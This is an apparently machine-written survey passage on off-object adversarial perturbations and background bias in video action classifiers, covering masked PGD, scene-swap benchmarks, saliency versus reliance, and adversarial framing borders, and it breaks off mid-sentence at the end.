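# Adversarial perturbations outside the object of interest in video classifiers

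## Video classifiers, attacks on part of the frame, and three meanings of attention

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and returns one label, usually an action such as "playing violin". An attacker can make it return a wrong label by slightly changing pixel values. Changing only the scenery, a logo in the corner or a border around the picture can be enough. Such a change is an off-object perturbation, an adversarial change confined to pixels outside the object of interest (the person or thing the correct label is about, here the violinist).

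Off-object attacks involve two lines of research, one on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to cause an error, and one on background bias, the tendency to predict the action that fits the scenery instead of the action performed. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, give the example of a person playing the violin on a baseball field, whom a model may label "playing baseball". They trace the bias to training data in which an action nearly always comes with the same surroundings, as skiing comes with snow. Background bias and adversarial vulnerability are different weaknesses, and either could explain why an off-object attack works: the classifier may use the scenery as evidence, or a small change anywhere in the frame may be able to change its decision. Much of the evidence on this comes from still images.

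### How a clip becomes a label

In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) used clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, for C3D, an early 3D convolutional network. With three colour values per pixel, each clip contains 602,112 numbers. A 3D convolution slides a small block across the whole clip and computes a weighted sum at each position. In C3D, the block is three frames deep and three pixels high and wide. The output still has a time axis, which a 2D convolution over the same frames would collapse.

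Later networks shrink the volume in stages. In the 3D residual networks from *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017), the first layer halves height and width, and three later stages each halve time, height and width. The clip goes from 16×112×112 to 16×56×56, then 8×28×28, 4×14×14 and 2×7×7. The network holds 512 numbers at each of the last 98 positions and averages each number over all positions, which leaves 512 for the entire clip. A fully connected layer turns these into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

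The average weights every position equally, regardless of what the clip shows there. In a 7-by-7 map, 24 of the 49 positions are on the outer ring, so features centred near the edge of the frame make up almost half of the average, although each also depends on pixels further in.

A video transformer works differently. Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, cut the clip into tubelets, small blocks that span several frames. Tubelets of 2 frames by 16 by 16 pixels would divide the example clip into 8×7×7 = 392 pieces. The network maps each piece to a vector, called a token, and adds a learned code for its position. Self-attention layers then mix the tokens. Each layer multiplies the tokens by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

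$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each row of the softmax holds 392 weights that sum to one, and they set how much of every token's value goes into the new version of one token. After the last layer, the classifier takes either a special classification token or the average of all tokens and computes the class scores from it. *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) describes the same arrangement of tubelets, queries, keys and values for recent models.

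In the plain form of ViViT, every token interacts with every other from the first layer on, so a tubelet in the corner can affect one on the violinist in that layer. In a convolutional network, the region that can affect a given position grows layer by layer. Both families are still in use. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on video classifiers, covers 30 models, including ViViT and the convolutional network C3D.

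Three datasets recur in the video experiments. UCF101 has 13,320 videos in 101 action classes (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022, *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*). HMDB51 has about 6,000 videos in 51 classes (Tran, Wang and colleagues). Kinetics-400 has about 275,000 videos in 400 classes (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*).

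### The masked attack

Write $X$ for the clip, $y$ for its correct label, $f_\theta$ for the network with learned parameters $\theta$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change of the same shape as the clip that is small by some agreed measure and makes the label of $X+\delta$ differ from the label of $X$. An off-object attack adds a mask $M$, which is 0 on the object of interest and 1 everywhere else:

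$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(X+M\odot\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|M\odot\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the part of $\delta$ on the violinist becomes zero. The altered clip must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, used almost the same formula on still images. They attacked networks that label every pixel, and could, for example, perturb the road to change the labels of the cars. They call an attack indirect when the perturbed region does not overlap the region whose labels change.

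The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines what it limits. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. *VCR-Bench* uses 8/255, which is 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can make many faint changes or a few strong ones. A pixel-count budget (often written $\ell_0$) limits how many pixels change, but each of those pixels may take any value.

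The mask restricts the attacker differently under each budget. Suppose the violinist fills a quarter of the frame. Under $\ell_\infty$, the attacker can no longer change a quarter of the values, each of which could have moved by 8 levels. Under $\ell_2$, the attacker loses the same quarter of the locations but can still use the whole budget on the rest. A comparison between a whole-frame attack and a masked one therefore depends on the budget as well as on the network.

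The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on small images. Each step computes how the loss responds to every input value, moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then returns the result to the budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a mask, one step is

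$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,M\odot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(f_\theta(X+M\odot\delta_t),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the return to the budget, called projection. Here is one step on four grey pixels, with $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$ grey levels:

| | Violinist's sleeve | Curtain | Floor | Corner logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 60 | 252 |
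| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change so far | 0 | +7 | −3 | +3 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Masked step | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Change before projection | 0 | +9 | −5 | +5 |
| Change after projection | 0 | +8 | −5 | +3 |

The curtain pixel changes by +8, the most the budget allows. The logo pixel changes by only +3 because it starts at 252 and reaches white at 255. The sleeve pixel has the largest gradient of the four, but the mask keeps it unchanged. The floor pixel changes as much as the curtain pixel, even though its gradient is half as large, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient sizes over all pixels where $M$ is 1, so a large background can matter even if the network responds weakly to each of its pixels.

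An attack's strength depends on its step size. Kinfu and Vidal attacked a 3D residual network on UCF101, allowing changes anywhere in the frame, and found the strongest attack at a step of about $0.2(\epsilon+1)$, or 1.8 levels for a budget of 8. Smaller and larger steps both weakened it. With the right step, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 2.38%. An off-object attack may therefore fail because its step size was poorly tuned, so a low success rate means little unless the experimenters searched for a good step.

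Two measures of success are in common use. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate usually counts only the inputs that the network got right beforehand. In *VCR-Bench* the transformer VideoMAEv2 labelled about 84% of unaltered Kinetics-400 clips correctly, and attacks with no restriction to the background succeeded on 66% of those. The remaining 34% of 84% gives its robust accuracy, about 29%. (The test used 100 videos and averaged over several attacks.)

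Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, with $S$ the set of permitted perturbations. The outer minimisation is over the network's parameters, to keep the average loss over the data distribution $\mathcal D$ low even after the attack. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of clips, then updates the network on the altered clips. The perturbations in $S$ normally cover the whole frame; training against off-object attacks alone requires replacing $\delta$ with $M\odot\delta$. Any protection extends only to perturbations in $S$, so a network that withstands every change of up to 8 levels may still fail against a thin border of arbitrary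 colours.

### What counts as outside the object

Some attacks that leave the action recognisable are not off-object attacks. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues adds a single colour offset to each whole frame and varies it from frame to frame, so the attacker chooses only 48 numbers for a 16-frame clip. The offset changes the violinist as much as the wall behind, so the attack's success is not evidence about the background.

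Unlike a perturbation outside the object, a patch over it can hide the evidence for the correct label. Nakka and Salzmann's example of a direct attack is stickers on a traffic sign. By contrast, *Sparse-RS* (2020), a study of attacks on still images, describes changes to the pixels along the image border, 3% to 5% of the total, which leave the features of the correct class uncovered. The name "masked PGD" can mislead, because Kinfu and Vidal use it for an attack that perturbs a rectangle at a random position, which may overlap the performer.

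Even a patch beside the performer can cause errors just by being in the frame. To control for this, *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) includes plain black and random textures alongside the optimised textures it uses to attack current video models such as V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2.

Natural background changes, such as the violinist on the baseball field, are large, visible and not optimised. A classifier's error on them is evidence of background bias, but it does not show whether a faint, optimised change to the same pixels would also cause an error.

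Deciding what the mask should cover takes judgement. A mask that covers only people puts a violinist's bow in the background, although its motion is some of the best evidence for the label. Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, ran into this problem with clips of people handling things. In a class such as "Putting [something] onto [something]", the movement of the thing carries the action, and keeping only the person visible removes it. They located people with the search words "person" and "hand", located the handled things by name, and filled things and background with different colours. For their human-only clips, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, replace every pixel outside the human region with an average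 colour. If accuracy drops on such clips, the drop may be due as much to the missing violin as to the missing concert hall. Since the label "playing violin" names the instrument, the violin and bow belong to the object of interest, and an attack on the bow is not off-object.

The water under a surfer is harder to classify. It is background by position, because a mask around the surfer and board leaves it out. By meaning, it could be a core feature, which determines the true label, or a spurious one, which only correlates with the label in the training data. Mimetics, a test set of 713 clips that Fukuzawa and colleagues use, includes indoor surfing labeled as surfing, which makes the water spurious. If surfing requires a real wave, the water is core. An attack on the water is off-object either way, but a classifier that changes its label when the water disappears has made a clear mistake only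 if the water is spurious.

An added border lies outside the original frame. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018) puts the same learned border around every frame of every clip. This is a universal perturbation, meaning a single fixed change that causes errors on many inputs. The border is off-object because it leaves the performer's pixels alone, but it is not part of the background, which consists of pixels in the original frame. Its success therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relies on the background. If the bordered picture has to shrink to fit 112 by 112 pixels, the performer changes too, and separating the effect of shrinking from that of the learned border requires a comparison with a plain border of the same width.

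The method used to draw the mask can introduce errors. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) uses the object boxes that come with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A box around a violinist with one arm out also covers much of the wall behind, and putting that wall off limits makes the attack harder than necessary. Automatically drawn boxes can also miss part of the object, and *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) reports that a few of its perturbed pixels did not belong to the background. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) tries both segmentation and a prediction of where people would look, separating foreground from background halfway between the lowest and highest predicted values. A mask based on gaze could easily leave the violinist's legs in the background.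 In video, the mask must also follow the performer, and if the segmenter misses an arm in one frame, the attacker can perturb that arm.

### Three meanings of attention

Claims about where a network "attends" can refer to any of three quantities, only one of which directly measures the effect of changing the background.

Self-attention weights are the entries of the softmax in the transformer formula above. They are the proportions in which a layer mixes the tokens' values, and each layer usually has several sets of them. A token with a large weight does not necessarily decide the label, since its value may be near zero or later layers may cancel its contribution. Networks built purely from convolutions have no such weights.

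A saliency map is a picture of which pixels or regions a class score is sensitive to, or to which some method credits the score. The simplest kind plots the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for still images, works on a late convolutional layer instead. For class $c$ with score $y^c$, it averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$ and uses the averages as weights:

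$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so regions that count against the class appear blank on the map. The map is also coarse. On the last layer of the 3D network described earlier, it would have 7 by 7 cells per time step, each covering 16 by 16 pixels.

Reliance is how much the prediction changes when a region changes, regardless of what any map shows. Measuring it requires altering the region and running the network again. Fukuzawa and colleagues compare accuracy when the people are masked with accuracy when the background is masked. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) divides accuracy on background-only clips by accuracy on the originals. Zhou and colleagues paste a person from one action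 onto the background of another and count how often the predicted label matches the person's action and how often it matches the background's. Although it is a picture, an occlusion map also shows measured reliance, because it is made by covering one patch after another and recording the drop in the score.

An invented example shows how the three can disagree. Suppose a network decides between "playing violin" and "playing baseball" by a margin that is positive for violin. The margin is a weighted sum of values from three regions, and the weights are self-attention weights. (In a real transformer these would shift with the input; here they stay fixed.)

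| Region | Self-attention weight | Value in this clip | Change in margin per grey level | Value after a swap | Change in margin after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Concert hall | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −2.4 |
| Corner logo | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.6 + 1.2 + 0 = 1.8, so the label is "playing violin". The violinist has the largest self-attention weight. A gradient map would be brightest on the logo and blank on the hall, because the hall's value has levelled off and making the hall slightly brighter doesn't change it. But the classifier relies most on the hall. Removing the violinist only lowers the margin to 1.2, while replacing the hall with a ballpark lowers it to −0.6 and changes the label to "playing baseball".

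How much the classifier relies on a region also depends on how that region is changed. If an off-object attack is limited to 8 grey levels, changing the hall doesn't reduce the margin and changing the logo reduces it by at most 0.4, so the label stays the same. At 40 levels, if the logo's effect kept growing at the same rate, the margin would fall by 2.0 and the label would flip. The swap test would then identify the hall as the weakness, although the attack would succeed by changing the logo.

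## Controlled tests that swap or remove the background

Swapping the background behind a person tests whether a video classifier uses the scenery, without an attack. Zhou and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on five networks of different kinds, and all five predicted the action that fit the background more often than the action the person performed.

### Pasting one action onto another's background

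Chung and colleagues built the HAT Action Swap test set from Kinetics-400 in 2022. To make each clip, one network cuts the person out of a video, for example someone eating ice cream. Another erases the people from a video of a different class, such as a basketball game, and fills the holes with plausible surroundings. The person from the first video is then pasted onto this background.

The two scores are swap human accuracy, the share of clips the classifier labels with the person's action (here "eating ice cream"), and swap background error, the share it labels with the background's action ("playing basketball"). They can add up to less than 100% because the classifier may choose a third label.

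| Network | Labels to choose from | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71% | 26.24% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32% | 15.07% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.06% | 20.01% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81% | 55.41% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25% | 53.66% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46% | 58.91% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.29% | 48.84% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.73% | 48.39% |

The five-choice figures are not comparable with the 400-class ones. The five-choice test offers the person's action, the background's action and three random classes, so random guessing would score 20% on each measure. Removing the other 395 labels was enough to triple the accuracy of Slow-Only, a 3D convolutional network, on the person's action.

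With all 400 labels, Slow-Only predicted the background's action about 2.2 times as often as the person's, and CLIP about 3.5 times as often. CLIP and SigLIP2, which match single images to text labels, received only the middle frame of each clip and so had no motion information. CLIP's background error is lower than Slow-Only's, despite its higher ratio, because it predicted neither action in 81% of clips. InternVL3-78B, a language model that accepts video, came closest to predicting the two actions equally often.

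Larger models in the InternVL3 family recognised the person's action more often, but their background error hardly fell. Giving a model more frames per clip raised human accuracy and lowered background error. In 2022, Chung and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining a 3D convolutional network called CSN on 65 million extra videos. This also raised human accuracy, from 19.5% to 25.3%, but background error rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.1%.

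How often CLIP predicted the background's class instead of the person's action varied widely with the class that supplied the background. With backgrounds from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP predicted that label in 89.09% of clips and the person's action in only 3.64%. The next highest rates for the background's label were for "decorating the Christmas tree" (75.38%), "cutting pineapple" (70.37%), "ice skating" (69.39%) and "cleaning toilet" (68.09%). CLIP never predicted the background's label when the background came from "dancing ballet", "playing clarinet" or "washing feet". Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how distinctive the setting is. A clarinettist may play in a concert hall or outdoors, so no single setting indicates the label.

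HAT's definition of background may also affect its scores. HAT cuts out only the body, so the pineapple stays in the kitchen when the cook is removed, and the ice cream stays behind when the person eating it is moved to a basketball court. If the pineapple is part of the object of interest, as the violin is in "playing violin", then some of the error attributed to the background comes from reliance on an object. The scores therefore probably overstate how much classifiers rely on the scenery itself.

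### Checking for cut-and-paste artefacts

A classifier could fail because pasting leaves traces such as hard outlines and mismatched light. As a control, Chung and colleagues also pasted people onto backgrounds from other clips of the same class. One of their strongest networks, a 101-layer SlowFast, labelled 78.1% of ordinary clips correctly and 69.6% of these same-class pastes. The two sets of clips differ, but the comparison suggests that pasting lowered its accuracy by roughly 9 points. With a background from a random class, its accuracy dropped to 18.2%, and it labelled 33.6% of clips with the background's class.

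SlowFast's accuracy also depended on the kind of scenery. It recognised the person's action in 29.2% of videos when the new background came from a class with similar places and in 15.4% when it came from a class with very different ones. Artefacts alone are unlikely to explain that difference. On random swaps, the 74 networks that Chung and colleagues tested predicted the person's action 16.8% of the time on average, and the class the background came from 29.5% of the time.

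The same toolkit can also erase the people from a clip. The networks kept around 70% of their ordinary accuracy on these clips, compared with around 30% on clips showing only the person against a plain colour. The erased clips may still contain hints about the action, because a network that fills holes could paint in something typical of it. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) avoided such networks in its tests on still images because one might learn, for example, to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. It tiled the gap with strips of the remaining background instead.

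Chung and colleagues also compared swap human accuracy with a score based on Grad-CAM, which measures whether the brightest point of the map falls on the person. For the network they examined, the Grad-CAM score mostly followed how large the person was in the frame, with a correlation of 0.90 across classes, compared with 0.41 for swap human accuracy.

### Why the scenery lowers the training loss

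The bias starts with training data in which actions and places go together, a link that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, measure by counting. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs in scene $s$, then

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}N(s,a')},\qquad \text{PMI}(s,a)=\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(a)}.$$

The second quantity, pointwise mutual information, is positive when the action is more common in that scene than in the data as a whole. Dividing by $P(a)$ keeps actions that are common everywhere from seeming specific to that scene.

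Using such a link can lower the training loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose the performer is small and blurred, and the person's pixels alone favour "playing violin" over "playing baseball" by 3 to 2. The correct label then has probability 0.6, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.51. Suppose also that concert halls are 20 times as common behind violinists as behind baseball players. For a violinist in a concert hall, a network that uses this fact can raise the odds to 60 to 2, which raises the probability to 0.97 and cuts the loss to 0.03. If ballparks are 20 times as common behind baseball players as behind violinists, the same arithmetic gives the violinist on the baseball field odds of 3 to 40, and the network predicts "playing baseball".

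In general, write $O$ for the object's pixels, $B$ for the background and $H$ for the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach from the given inputs. Then

$$H(Y\mid O)-H(Y\mid O,B)=I(Y;B\mid O)\ge 0 ,$$

where $Y$ is the label and $I$ is the information that the background adds once the object is known. The scenery stops paying off only when it adds nothing, and the loss makes no distinction between evidence from the person and evidence from the place.

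Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, estimated how well scene features predict the action in real datasets. They trained a linear classifier to predict the actions in UCF101 from the features of a fixed network that had been trained to recognise places. Its accuracy was 59.7%, against 1% for guessing. They define a dataset's scene bias as the logarithm of the ratio of this accuracy to chance, here $\ln(59.7/1.0)=4.09$. For Diving48, a set of 48 kinds of dive filmed in much the same surroundings, the scene bias is 1.26, or an accuracy about 3.5 times chance.

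These figures describe datasets, but a classifier might ignore a cue in its training data. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) therefore tested both the data and the classifier in *Mimetics*. They painted grey boxes over all the people in Kinetics-400 and trained a 3D convolutional network on the masked clips. Although this network had never seen a person, it labelled 65.7% of the original clips correctly, compared with 74.5% for a network trained on the originals. Training on masked clips improved accuracy for some classes, from 62% to 72% for "long jump" and from 68.1% to 76.6% for "driving tractor". The network trained on the originals kept 38.7% accuracy when the boxes covered the people at test time, so it had learned to use the rest of the frame.

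In the reverse experiment, a network trained only on the boxes around people, with everything else grey, did almost as well, scoring 65.8% on the original clips. Either part of the frame is enough to classify many clips, although the boxes also contain some scenery, such as the snow around a skier.

### Mimes, empty scenes and rendered motion

Tests can also use real footage of actions in unusual places, which requires no pasting. For Mimetics, Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions and kept only those in which a human observer could recognise the action. A 3D network that scored 74.5% on Kinetics-400 classified 8.6% of these clips correctly. It predicted "massage back" for a man miming playing the piano on a covered table, and "shooting goal" for footballers who celebrated a goal by pretending to bowl. It scored 4.5% on the 584 clips with neither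 a relevant object nor a relevant scene.

The scenery accounts for only part of this drop. Mimes also lack the instrument or tool, which often belongs to the object of interest. Professional mime artists exaggerate as well, and the network scored 4.9% on their clips, compared with 9.8% on other people's. A network that used only body-pose features scored just 14.2%, but it had reached only 32.8% on Kinetics-400. It therefore kept over two fifths of its accuracy, while the network that used the full picture kept about a ninth. Across the models that Chung and colleagues compared, accuracy on Mimetics rose and fell with swap human accuracy, so the synthetic clips rank networks much as real ones do.

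Newer tests address video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words. In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed such models a snow-covered mountain with nobody on it, and the models reported a person skiing or snowboarding. Actions also misled the models about scenes: when people boxed in a library, the models described the place as a boxing ring. Chen and colleagues use ordinary clips and change only the question, asking about an action that is absent from the clip but has a high $P(a\mid s)$ and a positive PMI for the scene. Among ten open models, those good at confirming actions that occurred often failed to reject ones that did not, and stronger associations made the errors more frequent.

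None of these tests keeps the action exactly the same while the background changes, but computer graphics can. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) rendered the same motions, bodies and clothes in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. Accuracy for jogging and cartwheels was similar across the three settings, but accuracy for golf and celebrating varied strongly. The autumn park biased predictions towards a few actions, including golf, whatever the figure was doing.

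The same renderer produces the figure and the scene, so pasted edges can't explain the results. But the evidence is narrow because the study is mainly about skin tone and used the backgrounds as a preliminary check, all three scenes are outdoors, and two of the five networks performed near chance on rendered clips. The study still suggests that reliance on scenery varies by action, with distinctive whole-body movements less affected.

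### Still images and the worst available background

Xiao and colleagues took photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and pasted each object onto a background from either its own class or a random one. They used the difference in accuracy between the two to measure the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classified 96.3% of the original pictures correctly, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. Accuracy thus fell about 6 points with pasting and another 14 with misleading backgrounds. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds was only 6 points. Finer classes and more training data explained little of the difference between the two networks.

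The best-known figure from these tests is 87.5%, the share of objects for which at least one background in the collection makes the network predict the background's class. A random background misleads the network far less often. Even the most effective insect background made the network classify only about half of the non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% figure is therefore a worst case over natural backgrounds, and the search for them set no limit on how much pixels could change.

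Xiao and colleagues also found that about 35% of the pictures were classified correctly with their own background but not with a random one. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary benchmarks were better at guessing from backgrounds alone, but they were also less misled by wrong ones.

### What it costs to take the scenery away

Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 Kinetics classes and tested them on a smaller swap set. In the table, "people only" means everything except the segmented person is black. "Two branches" is a network that processes the original clip and the people-only clip separately and adds the results partway through. "Weighted focus" multiplies features on the person by $1+\alpha$ and features on the background by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ learned from the clip. "Swaps added" means half the training clips show a person pasted onto an unrelated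 place.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Person's action on swaps | Background's action on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| People only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Two branches | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| Weighted focus | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| Slow-Only, swaps added | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| Two branches, swaps added | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% |
| Weighted focus, swaps added | 23.9% | 22.5% | 1.9% |

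Removing the background nearly eliminated the background error but halved ordinary accuracy. Adding a people-only branch improved both, but the background error fell by only 3 to 4 points. Training on clips with swapped backgrounds reduced the background error more but lowered ordinary accuracy. Weighted focus trained on these clips performed almost exactly like the people-only network, as expected if it had learned to set $\alpha$ near 1 and ignore the background. On still images, Xiao and colleagues likewise found that training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the originals.

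Instructions can make language models rely less on the background. GPT-4o mini chose the background's action in 51.40% of five-choice questions under a neutral prompt and in 46.99% when told to ignore the surroundings. The best of 20 machine-written prompts lowered this to 41.55%, still about twice the 20% expected from random guessing.

Earlier researchers tried to remove scene information from a network's features while leaving the background in the video. Choi and colleagues added a second classifier that predicted the scene, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail. They also trained the main network to give maximally uncertain predictions when boxes covered the people. The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%. After retraining on new datasets, the main network's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101 and from 18.0%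 to 20.5% on Diving48. The relative gain was larger where the scene was less predictive of the action, although this pattern is based on seven data splits.

Background Erasing, from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, is a method for learning features without labels. It mixes one frame $x_k$ of a clip into every frame $x_j$,

$$\hat{x}_j=(1-\lambda)\,x_j+\lambda\,x_k ,$$

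with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3, and trains the network to produce similar features for the mixed and the original clip. The added frame cancels when one frame is subtracted from the next, so the movement survives at slightly lower contrast. Features that respond to movement therefore satisfy the demand more easily than features that respond to still content. That includes the performer's still appearance, so the method does not single out the background. Accuracy after retraining rose from 70.4% to 86.8% on UCF101 and from 47.9% to 62.4% on Diving48.

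Wang and colleagues then cropped the HMDB51 clips to the people. On the full clips, ordinary pretraining with Kinetics labels had beaten their method by 19.1 points (74.5% to 55.4%), but on the cropped clips the lead shrank to 2.9 points (43.5% to 40.6%). Much of the benefit of labelled pretraining apparently came from knowledge of the surroundings.

### The case for using context

Scenery is real evidence, so a classifier that ignores it loses useful information. Water, for example, makes swimming more likely. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when the object is blurred or distorted. On this view, a swapped clip gives the classifier misleading evidence. In the invented example above, the network that answers "playing baseball" has the right probabilities for its training data, and the people-only network's accuracy is halved because it discards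 the evidence in the background.

The usual reply is that context is useful but networks give it too much weight. Human observers could recognise every clip in Mimetics, and most ImageNet photographs contain an object that people can identify alone, so networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. A network that used context well would let clear evidence about the person override the setting. The empty mountain is harder to call a mistake, because a classifier with 400 fixed labels must name some action even when nobody is there, and "skiing" is then a sensible guess. A video-language model could have answered that the slope was empty.

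The reply is convincing where the person is large and sharp, but much less so where the person's pixels do little to identify the action. The dispute matters less for an off-object attack, because a classifier that uses the background for good reasons still lets an attacker influence the label from outside the object.

Swap tests cannot show whether a faint background change is enough to alter a video classifier's prediction, because reliance on scenery and vulnerability to small perturbations are different weaknesses. In Xiao and colleagues' image experiments, for example, training against small perturbations did not shrink the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds.

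## Attack experiments confined to pixels outside the object

In the 2018 experiments of *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, a learned border four pixels wide around otherwise unchanged videos lowered a network's accuracy on UCF101 from 85.95% to 2.05%. Other video attacks add frames, comments, logos or patches, but some of these can cover the performer, so they are weaker evidence about pixels outside the object. Direct comparisons between attacks on the object and attacks on the background come from still images.

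### A border around every frame

The attacked network was a 3D version of ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, which takes clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels. A border of width $W$ around a frame of height $h$ and width $w$ adds

$$2W(h+w+2W)$$

pixels. At width 4 this comes to 1,856 pixels, or 5,568 colour values, and the enlarged frame measures 120 by 120. Since the border never changes, the attacker chooses only these 5,568 values.

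Training starts with a border of random colours. Each step places the current border around every clip in a batch, computes the network's loss, and changes the border's colours in the direction that raises the loss. A sigmoid function keeps the colours within the valid range, and the network's parameters stay fixed. Training uses only the training videos, and the accuracies below are for validation videos, so the border's success does not depend on fitting it to particular clips.

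| Border width | Share of the enlarged frame | Accuracy, black border | Accuracy, random border | Accuracy, learned border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 84.94% | 82.57% | 65.77% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 84.73% | 80.53% | 22.12% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 84.75% | 81.11% | 9.45% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 84.59% | 79.74% | 2.05% |

The black border is a control for the effect of adding any border. It lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points, so neither the larger input nor the hard edge around the picture does much harm. Random colours lower accuracy by about 6 points at width 4, while the learned colours reduce it by 84 points and leave the network only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1%. The picture inside the border does not shrink, so every pixel of the performer reaches the network unchanged.

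The same method worked with narrower borders on still images. It cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 76.13% to 10.53% with a one-pixel border, 0.44% with a two-pixel border and 0.1% with a four-pixel border. The images measure 224 by 224 pixels, so a four-pixel border takes up 6.8% of the enlarged picture, the same share as a two-pixel border around the video frames. At that share, the video network's accuracy is 22.12% and the image network's is 0.1%. At 3.5%, their accuracies are 65.77% and 0.44%, respectively.

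The video network looks more resistant, but the comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs and training data. The image network chooses among 1,000 labels, many of them similar, and the video network among 101. At the 6.8% share, the image border has 3,648 pixels and the video border 912, so the attacker of the image network sets four times as many values. The video border stays the same throughout the clip, so the attack cannot exploit the network's response to motion. A border that changed from frame to frame might do more damage.

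On ImageNet, the border usually made the network predict "maypole", even when training was restarted from scratch. The suggested reason is that maypoles are colourful and a border can easily resemble one. The attack also worked with eight randomly chosen target labels, where a four-pixel border made the network predict the target for between 99.15% and 99.98% of images. The border therefore pushes the network towards a particular wrong label instead of just scattering its predictions, as a random disturbance would. The Grad-CAM maps published with these results also come from ImageNet photographs, not video.

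Some classifiers accept only one input size. Three further tests on ImageNet kept the size fixed, and a four-pixel border was effective in all of them:

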